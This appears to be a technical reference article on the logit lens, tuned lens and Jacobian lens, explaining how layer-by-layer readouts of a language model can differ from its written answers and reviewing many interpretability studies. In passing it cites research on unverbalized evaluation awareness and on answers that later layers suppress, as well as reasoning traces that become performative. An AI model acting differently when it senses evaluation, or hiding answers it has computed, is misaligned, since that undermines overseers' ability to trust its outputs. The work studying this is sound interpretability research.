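# The logit lens and the gap between a language model's internal answer probabilities and its written answers

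## How the logit lens works, and how a probability can fail to reach the text

The logit lens is a technique for looking inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and converts its internal numbers into probabilities for the next word only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that same conversion after earlier layers, such as layer 5 or layer 20, which gives a probability for every possible next word at each depth. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced it under that name in the post *interpreting GPT*. It has since become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs.

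The readings do not always match what the model writes. A word may rank first in the middle layers but fall by the last one, or it may keep a small probability to the end and almost never appear in the text. Sometimes the probabilities for the first word of a reply favour one answer, but the finished reply gives another. Some researchers take such gaps as signs of an ability that ordinary testing misses. How far that is justified depends on how the readings are produced.

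### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and its own way of splitting text into them. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper presenting a browser tool that lets non-experts try the logit lens. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that nostalgebraist studied, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

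The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). It keeps one vector of that length at each token position, and every layer adds something to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and define it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention heads add information from earlier positions but not later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform what is already there and add the result. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer puts there stays until another cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do this by adding the negative of something already present.

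After the last layer comes the output step. The network normalizes the vector, which means that it rescales it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, the token's logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

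p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The results are positive and add up to one. They form the final distribution, the only one used to generate text. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, so a logit has meaning only relative to the others. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, p(a)/p(b) = exp(z_a − z_b), because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels.

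To produce text, a program picks one token from the final distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Most chat systems instead sample at random, using settings described in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019). A temperature t divides every logit by t before the softmax, so values below 1 favour the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p. They excluded the rest because, when they sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2 Large, the tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together appeared often enough to make the text incoherent. Under either method, a token outside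 the kept set cannot appear, whatever probability the model gave it.

### Applying the output step early

Write h_l for the residual stream vector after layer l, and W_U for the unembedding. The logit lens at layer l is

softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

This is the model's own output step with h_l in the place of the last layer's vector. It needs no training and no new data. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the shortcut omits. If F_l is what the next layer adds, then h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l), and repeating this up to the top gives the final logits as

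W_U · norm(h_l + all the updates still to come)

The logit lens sets the updates from the remaining layers to zero. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise describes the result as the model's prediction "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream".

Definitions vary slightly between papers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the formula without the normalization. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count characters, normalizes first and also takes readings halfway through a layer, between the attention heads and the MLP. The normalization matters because without it, doubling a vector's length doubles the logits and sharpens the probabilities, even though its direction stays the same.

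The architecture does not guarantee that the lens will give sensible output. Nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer, perform the same computation as GPT-2, and produce gibberish under the lens. He gave two informal arguments for why GPT-2 would tend not to do this. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so it can easily learn to leave most of that vector unchanged. Weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

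The post applied the logit lens to a 48-layer GPT-2, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the test text. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right grammatical kind, then better guesses, and the distribution was often close to its final form long before the last layer. After "an aut", some layers favoured "oreceptor" before later ones reached the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, while the real abstract has "billion". A second test was an exception to this gradual convergence. When the prompt repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top guess only in the very last layers, even though the whole phrase was available to copy from earlier in the prompt.

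The GPT-2 readings almost never resembled the input token. Some months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had tried essentially the same method on BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* they fed every hidden layer to the output layer and got the input sentence back, with more than 80% of tokens correct at the intermediate layers of most of the models they tried (BERT-large did worse). The training targets are consistent with this difference, since BERT is trained to predict the token that belongs at each position and GPT-2 is trained to predict the token that comes next. What the lens shows therefore depends on the network, and the raw lens works badly enough on some later models that researchers have trained replacements for it.

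### An invented example

The table shows an imaginary model with four layers and a vocabulary of three tokens, "yes", "no" and "perhaps", at the position just after a yes-or-no question. The target token, the one we track, is "yes". The logits are invented, and the other values are calculated from them.

| Layer | Logits: yes, no, perhaps | exp of each logit | Sum | P(yes) | P(no) | P(perhaps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
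| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.00, 2.72, 7.39 | 11.11 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 2.5, 2, 1 | 12.18, 7.39, 2.72 | 22.29 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 5, 3, 1 | 148.41, 20.09, 2.72 | 171.22 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 (final) | 4, 6, 1 | 54.60, 403.43, 2.72 | 460.75 | 11.8% | 87.6% | 0.6% |

P(yes) at layer 3, for instance, is 148.41 divided by 171.22. The target starts with the lowest probability, has the highest at layers 2 and 3, and ends well below "no". A fall like this over the last layers, after an earlier peak, is called late attenuation.

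Most of the fall in P(yes) at the last layer comes from the rise in the logit of "no". The layer lowered the logit of "yes" by 1 and raised that of "no" by 3. The first change alone would have left P(yes) at 70.5%, while the second alone would have reduced it to 26.8%. The final logit of "yes" is 4, which is higher than the 2.5 with which it led at layer 2. A token's probability can fall just because a competitor's logit rises, so the fall alone doesn't show whether any layer acted on the token itself.

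In the same example, the sampling settings change how often "yes" appears, even though the network and its final distribution stay the same. At temperature 1, about one reply in eight would open with "yes". At temperature 0.5, the logits double to 8, 12 and 2, and the share of "yes" falls to 1.8%. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.85, "no" alone fills the nucleus, so "yes" never appears. Greedy decoding also gives "no" every time.

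### Rank, probability and ratio

When a vocabulary has fifty thousand or more tokens, the common measures of a token's standing can conflict, though with three tokens the choice of measure hardly matters. A good deal of disagreement about what a lens plot shows comes from these conflicts.

Rank is the easiest measure to misread, because a token can rank near the top of the vocabulary and still have almost no chance of being sampled. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports the average probabilities that Gemma4-31B-it, a Google model, gives to the first token of its replies to school arithmetic problems. The top token gets 0.995, and the twentieth gets about 0.0000003. At temperature 1, a token with that probability would come up about once in three million draws. In the base version of the same model, before the post-training that turns a text predictor into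 an assistant, the probabilities fall off much less steeply, so the same rank corresponds to a quite different probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that rank changes only when one logit overtakes another, so it hides every other change.

Probability has the opposite problem. It changes smoothly, but the same change in a logit can move it by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started (for example, from 0.15% to about 1.1%, or from 27% to 73%). Near the top, large changes in the logit barely move the probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a token that goes from 99% to 99.9999%, a change of less than one point that requires its logit to rise by 9.22. Near the bottom, *Answer, Assemble, Ace*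 (2024) observes, a token that some component pushes down can't be distinguished from an average token, because both have practically zero probability after the softmax. A steady climb in the logit can therefore look like a sudden jump on a plot of probability against layer, and a reader may attribute to one layer an increase that built up over twenty.

For that reason Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, for example the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The layers' contributions to this difference add up, apart from the effect of the normalization. The difference also converts directly into a ratio of probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average difference of 3.5 between two names, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the first.

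But a ratio doesn't show how much probability the two answers have in total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that P(yes) is one in a billion and P(no) one in a million at one layer, and that both are one in a million at a later layer. The ratio P(yes)/P(no) has risen a thousandfold, but nearly all of the probability is still on other tokens, perhaps "I" or "The", and one reply in a million would start with "yes". The ratio rises by the same amount if "yes" stays at one in a million while "no" falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how this can mislead in practice. An intervention that simply damages a model flattens its distribution, which lowers the probability of the wrong answer along with everything else that was high. The logit difference then improves without any gain in the right answer.

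These choices change published results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) copied MLP outputs from one run of GPT-2 XL into another to find where the model retrieves facts about a subject. The last token of the subject's name stood out much more when they measured the effect in probability than in logit difference, even though the model and interventions were the same. It is sensible, as Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend, to compute several measures and look at each token's own logit and probability before trusting a ratio.

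### Three kinds of gap

Researchers say "the model's internal answer differs from its output" about several different situations. The three names below are this reference's own labels.

A **layer gap** is a difference between the target token's probability in an intermediate readout and its probability in the final distribution. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) planted a concept in the activations of a 64-layer Qwen model and asked the model whether it could detect one. The logit lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, but the last two or three layers sharply reduced it.

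A **sampling gap** is a shift in the final distribution that is too small to show up in the sampled text. With the plainest prompt in the same experiment, the planted concept raised the final probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, which is one more "yes" per thousand replies.

A **wording gap** is a mismatch between the first-token probabilities and the answer in the full text. On a multiple-choice question, "B" may be the most probable of the four option letters as the first token, while the reply opens with "My answer is" and ends in "C". *My Answer is C* (2024) found that scoring instruction-tuned models by the first token heavily misrepresents what they write.

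The three gaps have different causes and need different tests. A layer gap lies between two depths of a single run. Either the later layers changed the scores or the lens misread the earlier vector, and finding out which requires a better lens or an intervention on the layers in question. A sampling gap occurs because answers with small probabilities are seldom sampled, and it involves no conflict inside the network. It disappears when the final distribution is read directly, which takes far less computation than counting replies. Separating 0.2% from 0.3% by sampling, at the customary 5% significance level and 80% power, takes roughly 39,000 replies in each condition. Neither approach helps with a wording gap, because the answer comes several tokens after the position where the probabilities were read. The only check is to read whole replies.

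One experiment can contain more than one of these gaps. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment had both a layer gap and a sampling gap. They made a wording gap less likely by fixing the start of the reply, so that the model's next token came straight after "The answer is".

### Why a readout is not an unspoken sentence

An intermediate readout is a list of scores for a single token at a single position, not a sentence that the model was about to say. A sentence takes many runs of the model, each of which depends on the tokens picked before it, and no program picks a token at layer 20. The usual vocabulary makes this easy to forget. nostalgebraist wrote of what GPT "believes" after each step, with the word in quotation marks, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) speaks of the "evolution of belief" across layers. Layers 21 onwards are as much a part of the calculation as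 the first 20. In a given case, they may suppress an answer that the earlier layers had worked out, but establishing this takes evidence about what those layers do, beyond a lens plot.

An example from Lincroft and colleagues shows how little a single plot can establish. In a workshop for philosophy students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and inspected its layers with the logit lens. Several layers ranked "steward" highly, and the last layer ranked "co" first. This is weak evidence that the model first favored a gender-stereotyped answer and then dropped it, because "co" is only a fragment, presumably of "copilot", and "steward" may have been one loose association among many. The participant was unsure how to draw firm conclusions from the plot, which seems right.

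*The Latin Substrate* (2026) treats its lens results as a sign of what one can decode from a layer, not as direct evidence of cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise calls the method correlational. To learn whether the network uses what the lens shows, one has to change the vector and watch the output. One way to do this is activation patching, which copies a vector from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which their model completed with "Rome". When they replaced a layer-20 vector in that prompt with the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the completion changed to "Paris". The lens had ranked "France" first for the copied vector and "Paris" third.

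## What an intermediate readout measures

During training, the unembedding multiplies only vectors from the last layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states that the logit lens reads an earlier layer's vector correctly only if a concept at that layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

The condition roughly holds near the top of the network, because few updates remain. It holds less well in earlier layers, to a degree that depends on the model. A layer gap in a plot can therefore be an artifact of the lens. The two main replacements, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, correct the readings in different ways, and each can create or remove gaps.

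### How the raw lens misreads a layer

Suppose a network stores "the answer is yes" along one axis of the residual stream at layer 20, and later layers move it to the axis that the unembedding maps to "yes". The information is fully present at layer 20, but the lens gives "yes" an ordinary score. Belrose and colleagues call this change in how layers represent the same feature "representational drift". As evidence, they compared the covariance matrices of the vectors at different layers, which record the directions in which the vectors vary and how strongly. In Pythia 12B, an open model from EleutherAI, two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, the similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The covariance at the final layer, whose coordinates the lens uses, often differed sharply from that of the layers just before it.

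The final normalization causes a different kind of error. In most current models, it divides the vector by its size and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which was trained on last-layer vectors. The lens divides by the size of the layer-20 vector, while the real output step divides by the size of the last one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the layer-20 vector has size 10 and the lens shows "yes" ahead of "no" by 5 logits, or 148 to 1. Later layers add content unrelated to either token, and the vector grows to size 50. Dividing by this larger size shrinks the lead to 1 logit, or less than 3 to 1. Counting only these two tokens, P(yes) drops from 99% to 73%, so the plot shows late attenuation even though no layer added anything against "yes".

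*LLM Microscope* (2025) leaves out the normalization, but this makes the probabilities no easier to compare across layers, because they then depend on the vector's length. Ranks are safer in this respect, because dividing a vector by a positive number scales all the logits equally and keeps their order. The normalization's learned weights can still change that order.

Belrose and colleagues also found that the raw lens is biased. They averaged the probability that it gives each vocabulary token over a large sample of text, and did the same for the final distribution. An unbiased lens would give the same averages. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

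D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p(i) · log₂(p(i)/q(i))

which is zero when two distributions are identical and otherwise positive, in bits. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, another EleutherAI model, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of the smallest Pythia model they used and of Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times larger, differ by 0.0068 bits.

If the lens overrates "yes" at layer 30 on text of every kind, "yes" will tend to fall between layer 30 and the output whatever the question was, so the fall carries no information about that question. This undermines describing a lens plot as a belief that changes as evidence comes in, because a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict. Comparison with a control token or a control prompt guards against mistaking the lens's bias for a response to the question. *Silent Dissent* (2026),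 for instance, counts how often the entity it tracks appears among the lens's top 100 tokens and subtracts the same count for a control entity.

The raw logit lens barely works on some models. Nostalgebraist found in 2021 that it extracted nothing useful from the GPT-Neo family, and had partial success with an extended version that keeps the last layer and skips only the ones in between. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The example uses a single prompt, an excerpt from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and the plot apparently uses the extended version, so layer 21 isn't a general threshold for the model. With BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and Meta's small OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. A high probability for "yes"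 in a middle layer of such a model might mean only that the prompt's last word was "yes".

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens by changing two things in the formula. The updates that the logit lens sets to zero need not average zero, and a network may come to rely on their average as a constant offset. So the authors put a learned vector b_l in place of the zero. To correct for drift they then added a learned matrix A_l, which maps the coordinates of layer l to those of the last layer:

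TunedLens_l(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

A matrix and a constant together make an affine map, and the paper calls each pair (A_l, b_l) a translator. There is one per layer, while the unembedding and the model itself stay frozen. For vectors of 1,600 entries, a translator has about 2.6 million adjustable numbers. Training starts from the identity, a map that returns its input unchanged, so the tuned lens at first equals the logit lens. It then minimizes

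E[ D_KL( final distribution ‖ TunedLens_l(h_l) ) ]

over ordinary text. The translator's target is the model's own output, including its mistakes. The choice is deliberate, because a classifier trained on correct answers might learn things that the model doesn't know. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators needed less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

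The translators clearly outperformed the raw lens on the paper's measures. Bias was much lower on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and perplexity was lower at every depth across the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. (Perplexity measures how well a distribution predicts the actual next token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens has a perplexity of 20.) The translators also gave some support to drift as the explanation. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers, and it lost more accuracy when the two layers' covariances were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

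A lens can predict well without relying on the same features as the network, so the paper added a causal test. It first searched for the directions in the vector that most affect the lens's output when erased. Erasing a direction means setting the vector's component along it to its average value. The paper then erased each direction in the model's own vectors and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. A further experiment on Pythia 160M replaced the components along the ten most influential directions with their values from another input. The lens's output and the model's output tended to shift in similar ways, more so at later layers, and somewhat more so for the tuned lens than for the raw one.

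This test can miss information that matters for studying gaps. If the middle layers write something into the residual stream that later layers cancel on every prompt, erasing it doesn't change the output, so it has no influence on the model. Training a lens to match the output doesn't push the lens to show this information either, so the lens can omit it and still pass the test perfectly.

### What fitting to the output removes

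The same holds for milder suppression. If the last layers lower "yes" by 4 logits on every prompt, training will set the translator's constant to lower it by 4 as well. The raw lens then shows a layer gap that the tuned lens doesn't, so a tuned-lens plot without a gap can't rule out suppression that is the same on every prompt.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on what is being studied. Later layers that always subtract 4 from "yes" are arithmetically the same as a raw lens that is biased towards "yes" by 4. The shift is useful for studying whether a network lowers "yes" in general. It is better left out when testing whether the network lowered "yes" for one question in particular, since a shift that is the same everywhere can't distinguish that question from any other.

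A tuned lens can still reveal an answer that later layers suppress if the suppression occurs only under certain conditions, especially conditions that are rare in the lens's training text. Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts that contained wrongly labelled examples and measured the accuracy of the tuned lens's predictions at each layer. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. The lens's translators had learned from general text, where such misleading examples are presumably uncommon.

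The choice of fitting text therefore matters, and so does the choice of model. A lens fitted to a base model cannot have learned any suppression that post-training added. Belrose and colleagues used a lens fitted to LLaMA 13B on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA, and found it nearly as good as a lens fitted to Vicuna. At worst, its KL divergence from the final distribution was 0.3 bits per byte higher. But these averages cover tokens at all positions, so they could hide a large change to one word at the start of a reply.

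Besides absorbing suppression, the fitted map can produce an answer that later layers have yet to compute, because an early vector may contain clues to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where the team works. One prompt required the model to work out a planet and then its colour. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while another lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant. With the constant removed, the two gave nearly the same readouts. The constant is the same for every input, so at those depths the tuned lens's readout mostly reflected which tokens are common.

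Other comparisons also suggest that the tuned lens is not simply a better version of the raw one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) studied steering, in which researchers add a vector to a layer to push the output towards a chosen answer. It tested steering at all 26 layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B on five families of tasks. The layer that scored highest under the raw lens was the best or nearly the best place to steer in four families, compared with one family for the tuned lens. For analogies, steering worked best at layer 24, which also scored highest under the raw lens. Layer 21 scored highest under the tuned lens, but steering there had 8% of the effect it had at layer 24. *LatentLens* (2026) measured how often a lens gave interpretable words for pieces of an image in models that process both images and text. The tuned lens scored 1.8 percentage points higher than the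 raw lens on one pairing of language model and image encoder, and lower on the other three.

An affine map also cannot reproduce everything that later nonlinear layers do. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that some attention heads write vectors that favour the answer only after a later MLP processes them. These heads score low on the paper's metric with or without a tuned lens.

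### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, rests on a different question: if a vector at layer l changed very slightly, how would the last layer change? For one source position t and one target position t′, the answer is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the output vector changes with the j-th number of the input vector. The J-lens averages these matrices:

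J_l = E over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ]

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

The average covers source positions, target positions (the source position and all later ones), and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, sampled to resemble pretraining data. The result is one square matrix, J_l, per layer. Setting J_l to the identity gives back the logit lens. The default matrix measures the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. It therefore leaves out anything the last layer does to a token, including suppressing it.

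The averaging is meant to separate what a vector generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one particular context. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call this averaging the conceptual heart of the method in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. The averaging also discards information. In the model that *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) analyses, it gives more weight to directions that have similar effects across contexts and across distances between tokens, while effects specific to one context tend to average out. The network could therefore use a concept in its own way for one narrow task without that concept appearing in the lens.

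Because t′ covers later positions, a token can rank high because the model is likely to write it soon, or might write it in other circumstances, even if it is unlikely to write it next. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top J-lens token was "orange" across a range of layers, but the model went on to write the rest of the word. The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. Through most of the network, its KL divergence from the final distribution was higher than even the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature. A J-lens "yes" followed by a written "no" is therefore not necessarily evidence of a layer gap, since the model may have been about to write "no, although some would say yes". The softmax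 percentages here are scores for the model's disposition to write a token, and should not go on the same axis as next-token probabilities.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the expected next token. A lens succeeded if the concept was among its top k tokens at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, by a modest margin over the logit lens on two and a large one on the others, and the tuned lens came last. This test favors a lens whose top tokens vary from layer to layer, because a lens that repeats its forecast of the next token has fewer chances to pass. But the J-lens also did best in interventions on the multi-step prompts, where erasing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the direction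 from either other lens.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offers an explanation of the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A regression such as the tuned lens learns what the last layer usually contains when a given vector appears earlier, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the vector, which is too small to trigger that later computation. He notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only mildly in Anthropic's tests, so most of the measured gain comes from including future tokens. For example, when a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up "basketball", which is unlikely as the next word but plausible a little later.

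Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), at Alibaba, show in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the contrast between Jacobians and regression is a matter of how the vectors are distributed. Let f be the function from a layer's vector to the average of the present and later final vectors. If h follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best least-squares fit, so the average Jacobian and the regression coincide. A one-dimensional example shows how they can differ when h is not Gaussian. Let f(h) = h³, with derivative 3h². If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If h is always either −1 or +1, the average derivative is still 3, but the regression slope is 1, because h³ then equals h. Dehaene and Naccache remark that the activations the J-lens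 picks out are highly non-Gaussian, with many small values and occasional large spikes, so the methods may differ on real models. The tuned lens is also fitted to a different target, the next-token distribution, which accounts for some of the difference regardless of how the vectors are distributed.

### Limits and replications of the Jacobian lens

The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can only name concepts that a single token expresses. In one transcript from Gurnee and colleagues, "blackmail" appears as the fragments "black" and "ext". The researchers propose an extension for longer words, built from the average activations just before a word would appear, but say it shares some of the tuned lens's faults. The readouts are an unordered list, so they don't show how the concepts relate to one another. Some top tokens make no sense to the researchers. In the first third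 of the network, the readouts are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold something the lens fails to read.

Yan and colleagues' analysis suggests that a failure of the lens is at least part of the explanation. They identify two sources of error, curvature that no linear map can follow and departure from a Gaussian distribution, and both were largest in the early layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A small share of position pairs dominates the average. These are mostly pairs of neighbouring positions, along with a few positions that influence, or depend on, many others. "What the model may say later" therefore often means what it may say within the next few tokens. Building the lens only from the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects improved its readouts.

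Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft of the paper, and he repeated several of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They built their lens from only 25 sequences. They replicated the results on multilingual prompts and typing errors. A test on loose associations scored poorly, but the results looked sound when they read the individual cases. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda attributes to possible mistakes on their side or to a weaker model. On questions that need several steps, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the direction for the final answer (Paris) always worked better than swapping the direction for the intermediate step (France). He suspects that the facts were too easy and that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are closely related. He accepts the paper's core claims and expects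 the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses, though with many false positives.

*JLence*, a from-scratch reproduction on smaller Qwen and Gemma models, checked its computed Jacobians against direct numerical perturbations and found agreement to within about 1 to 2%. This confirms the calculation more than the interpretation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It used J-lens scores at the start of a reply to predict whether a specially trained model would emit a certain marker. The readout taken from Anthropic's work had a median score of 0.531 over four benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score based on a longer list of words reached 0.717 with the same lens, so the choice of target tokens mattered a great deal.

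The newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's objection that the Jacobian step adds little because the logit lens already captures much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues agree that the logit lens captures much of this structure, and they call it very useful in practice, though less reliable in earlier layers. Their tests and Nanda's partial replication provide evidence that the Jacobian step does add something, mainly in the middle of the network and for words the model is not about to write.

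### When lenses disagree

The table below compares the three lenses on a hypothetical example. At a middle layer, "yes" leads "no" by 3 logits, and the later layers change that lead in one of three ways. The example ignores normalization and assumes nothing else changes. Counting only these two tokens, a lead of 3 gives "yes" a 95% probability, a lead of 0.75 gives it 68%, and a lead of −1 gives it 27%.

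| What the later layers do to the lead | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 4 on every prompt | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Cut it to a quarter on every prompt | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Subtract 4, but only on a kind of prompt missing from the fitting text | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

The tuned lens accounts for both kinds of regular change, the proportional cut and the constant subtraction. The Jacobian lens accounts for only the proportional cut, because the derivative of a constant is zero and the lens has no constant term of its own. All three lenses show a gap when the suppression is specific to unusual prompts, which is when a gap is most informative about the question at hand.

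Comparisons so far have found fairly small differences in how many gaps each lens reports. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for suppressed answers in Minerva-7B, an Italian-English model, using 125 cases. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, the J-lens flagged 25 prompts and the logit lens flagged 21. About one in six of the gaps in that range depended on which of the two lenses was used. The J-lens also flagged two or three more prompts than the logit lens in every other range of layers.

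*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports much closer agreement. It used the logit lens to label whether a model favoured the correct answer at each step of its written reasoning, and a tuned lens gave the same label at least 99.2% of the time. This is reassuring for such yes-or-no labels, but two lenses can agree on a label while their probabilities differ widely. The paper also fitted its tuned lens on only 30 examples, which is very few for maps of this size. Agreement fell to about 75% with Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a separate prompt and has the model put it into words. In nearly all of the disagreements, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens did not, so the logit lens missed answers far more often than it falsely detected them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares the internal workings of different models, likewise found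 no significant change in its results when it replaced the logit lens with a tuned one, but it calls this check exploratory because it covered only 100 prompts and a single training run.

Sometimes the choice of lens matters much more. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the raw lens's score for geography on a Qwen model fell to 0.002 at layer 27, the last layer, while the tuned lens scored 0.576. The paper treats the drop as an artefact, though on a plot it would look as if the answer had disappeared just before the output. On Gemma, both lenses showed an anomaly at the last layer.

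Agreement among the lenses is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All three use the same unembedding and can read out only single tokens. They have to converge in the last few layers, where little computation remains, so agreement there is evidence only that the software works correctly. Agreement in the middle of the network is stronger evidence. If the logit lens and the J-lens both rank "yes" highly at 60% depth, drift is a less likely explanation, and a "yes" direction at that layer probably does push the model towards saying "yes" in many contexts. This doesn't establish that it did so on the prompt in question. In the Minerva study's interventions, changing the vector along the target token's direction corrected 11 answers, while changing it along a random direction or an unrelated token's direction corrected none.

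## Layer-by-layer readings on ordinary questions

A token that peaks in the middle layers and then falls may be a correct answer that the later layers lose, an intermediate result on the way to a different answer, or an early default that better candidates replace. Only the first gives any reason to distrust the written answer, but all three can produce the same curve. The studies below ran models on prompts without inserting anything into their activations and followed chosen tokens from layer to layer. Several then intervened to find out what the fall meant.

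### Correct answers that lose at the end

In the best-known case, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023, *Overthinking the Truth*) gave models text-classification tasks in which every worked example had the wrong label. In a sentiment task, for instance, positive examples were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They tested 11 models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on 14 datasets, with 1,000 prompts for each pairing of model and dataset and up to 40 examples per prompt. For tasks with two labels, they counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability exceeded that label's median probability across the dataset, so that a constant lean towards one label could not raise the score.

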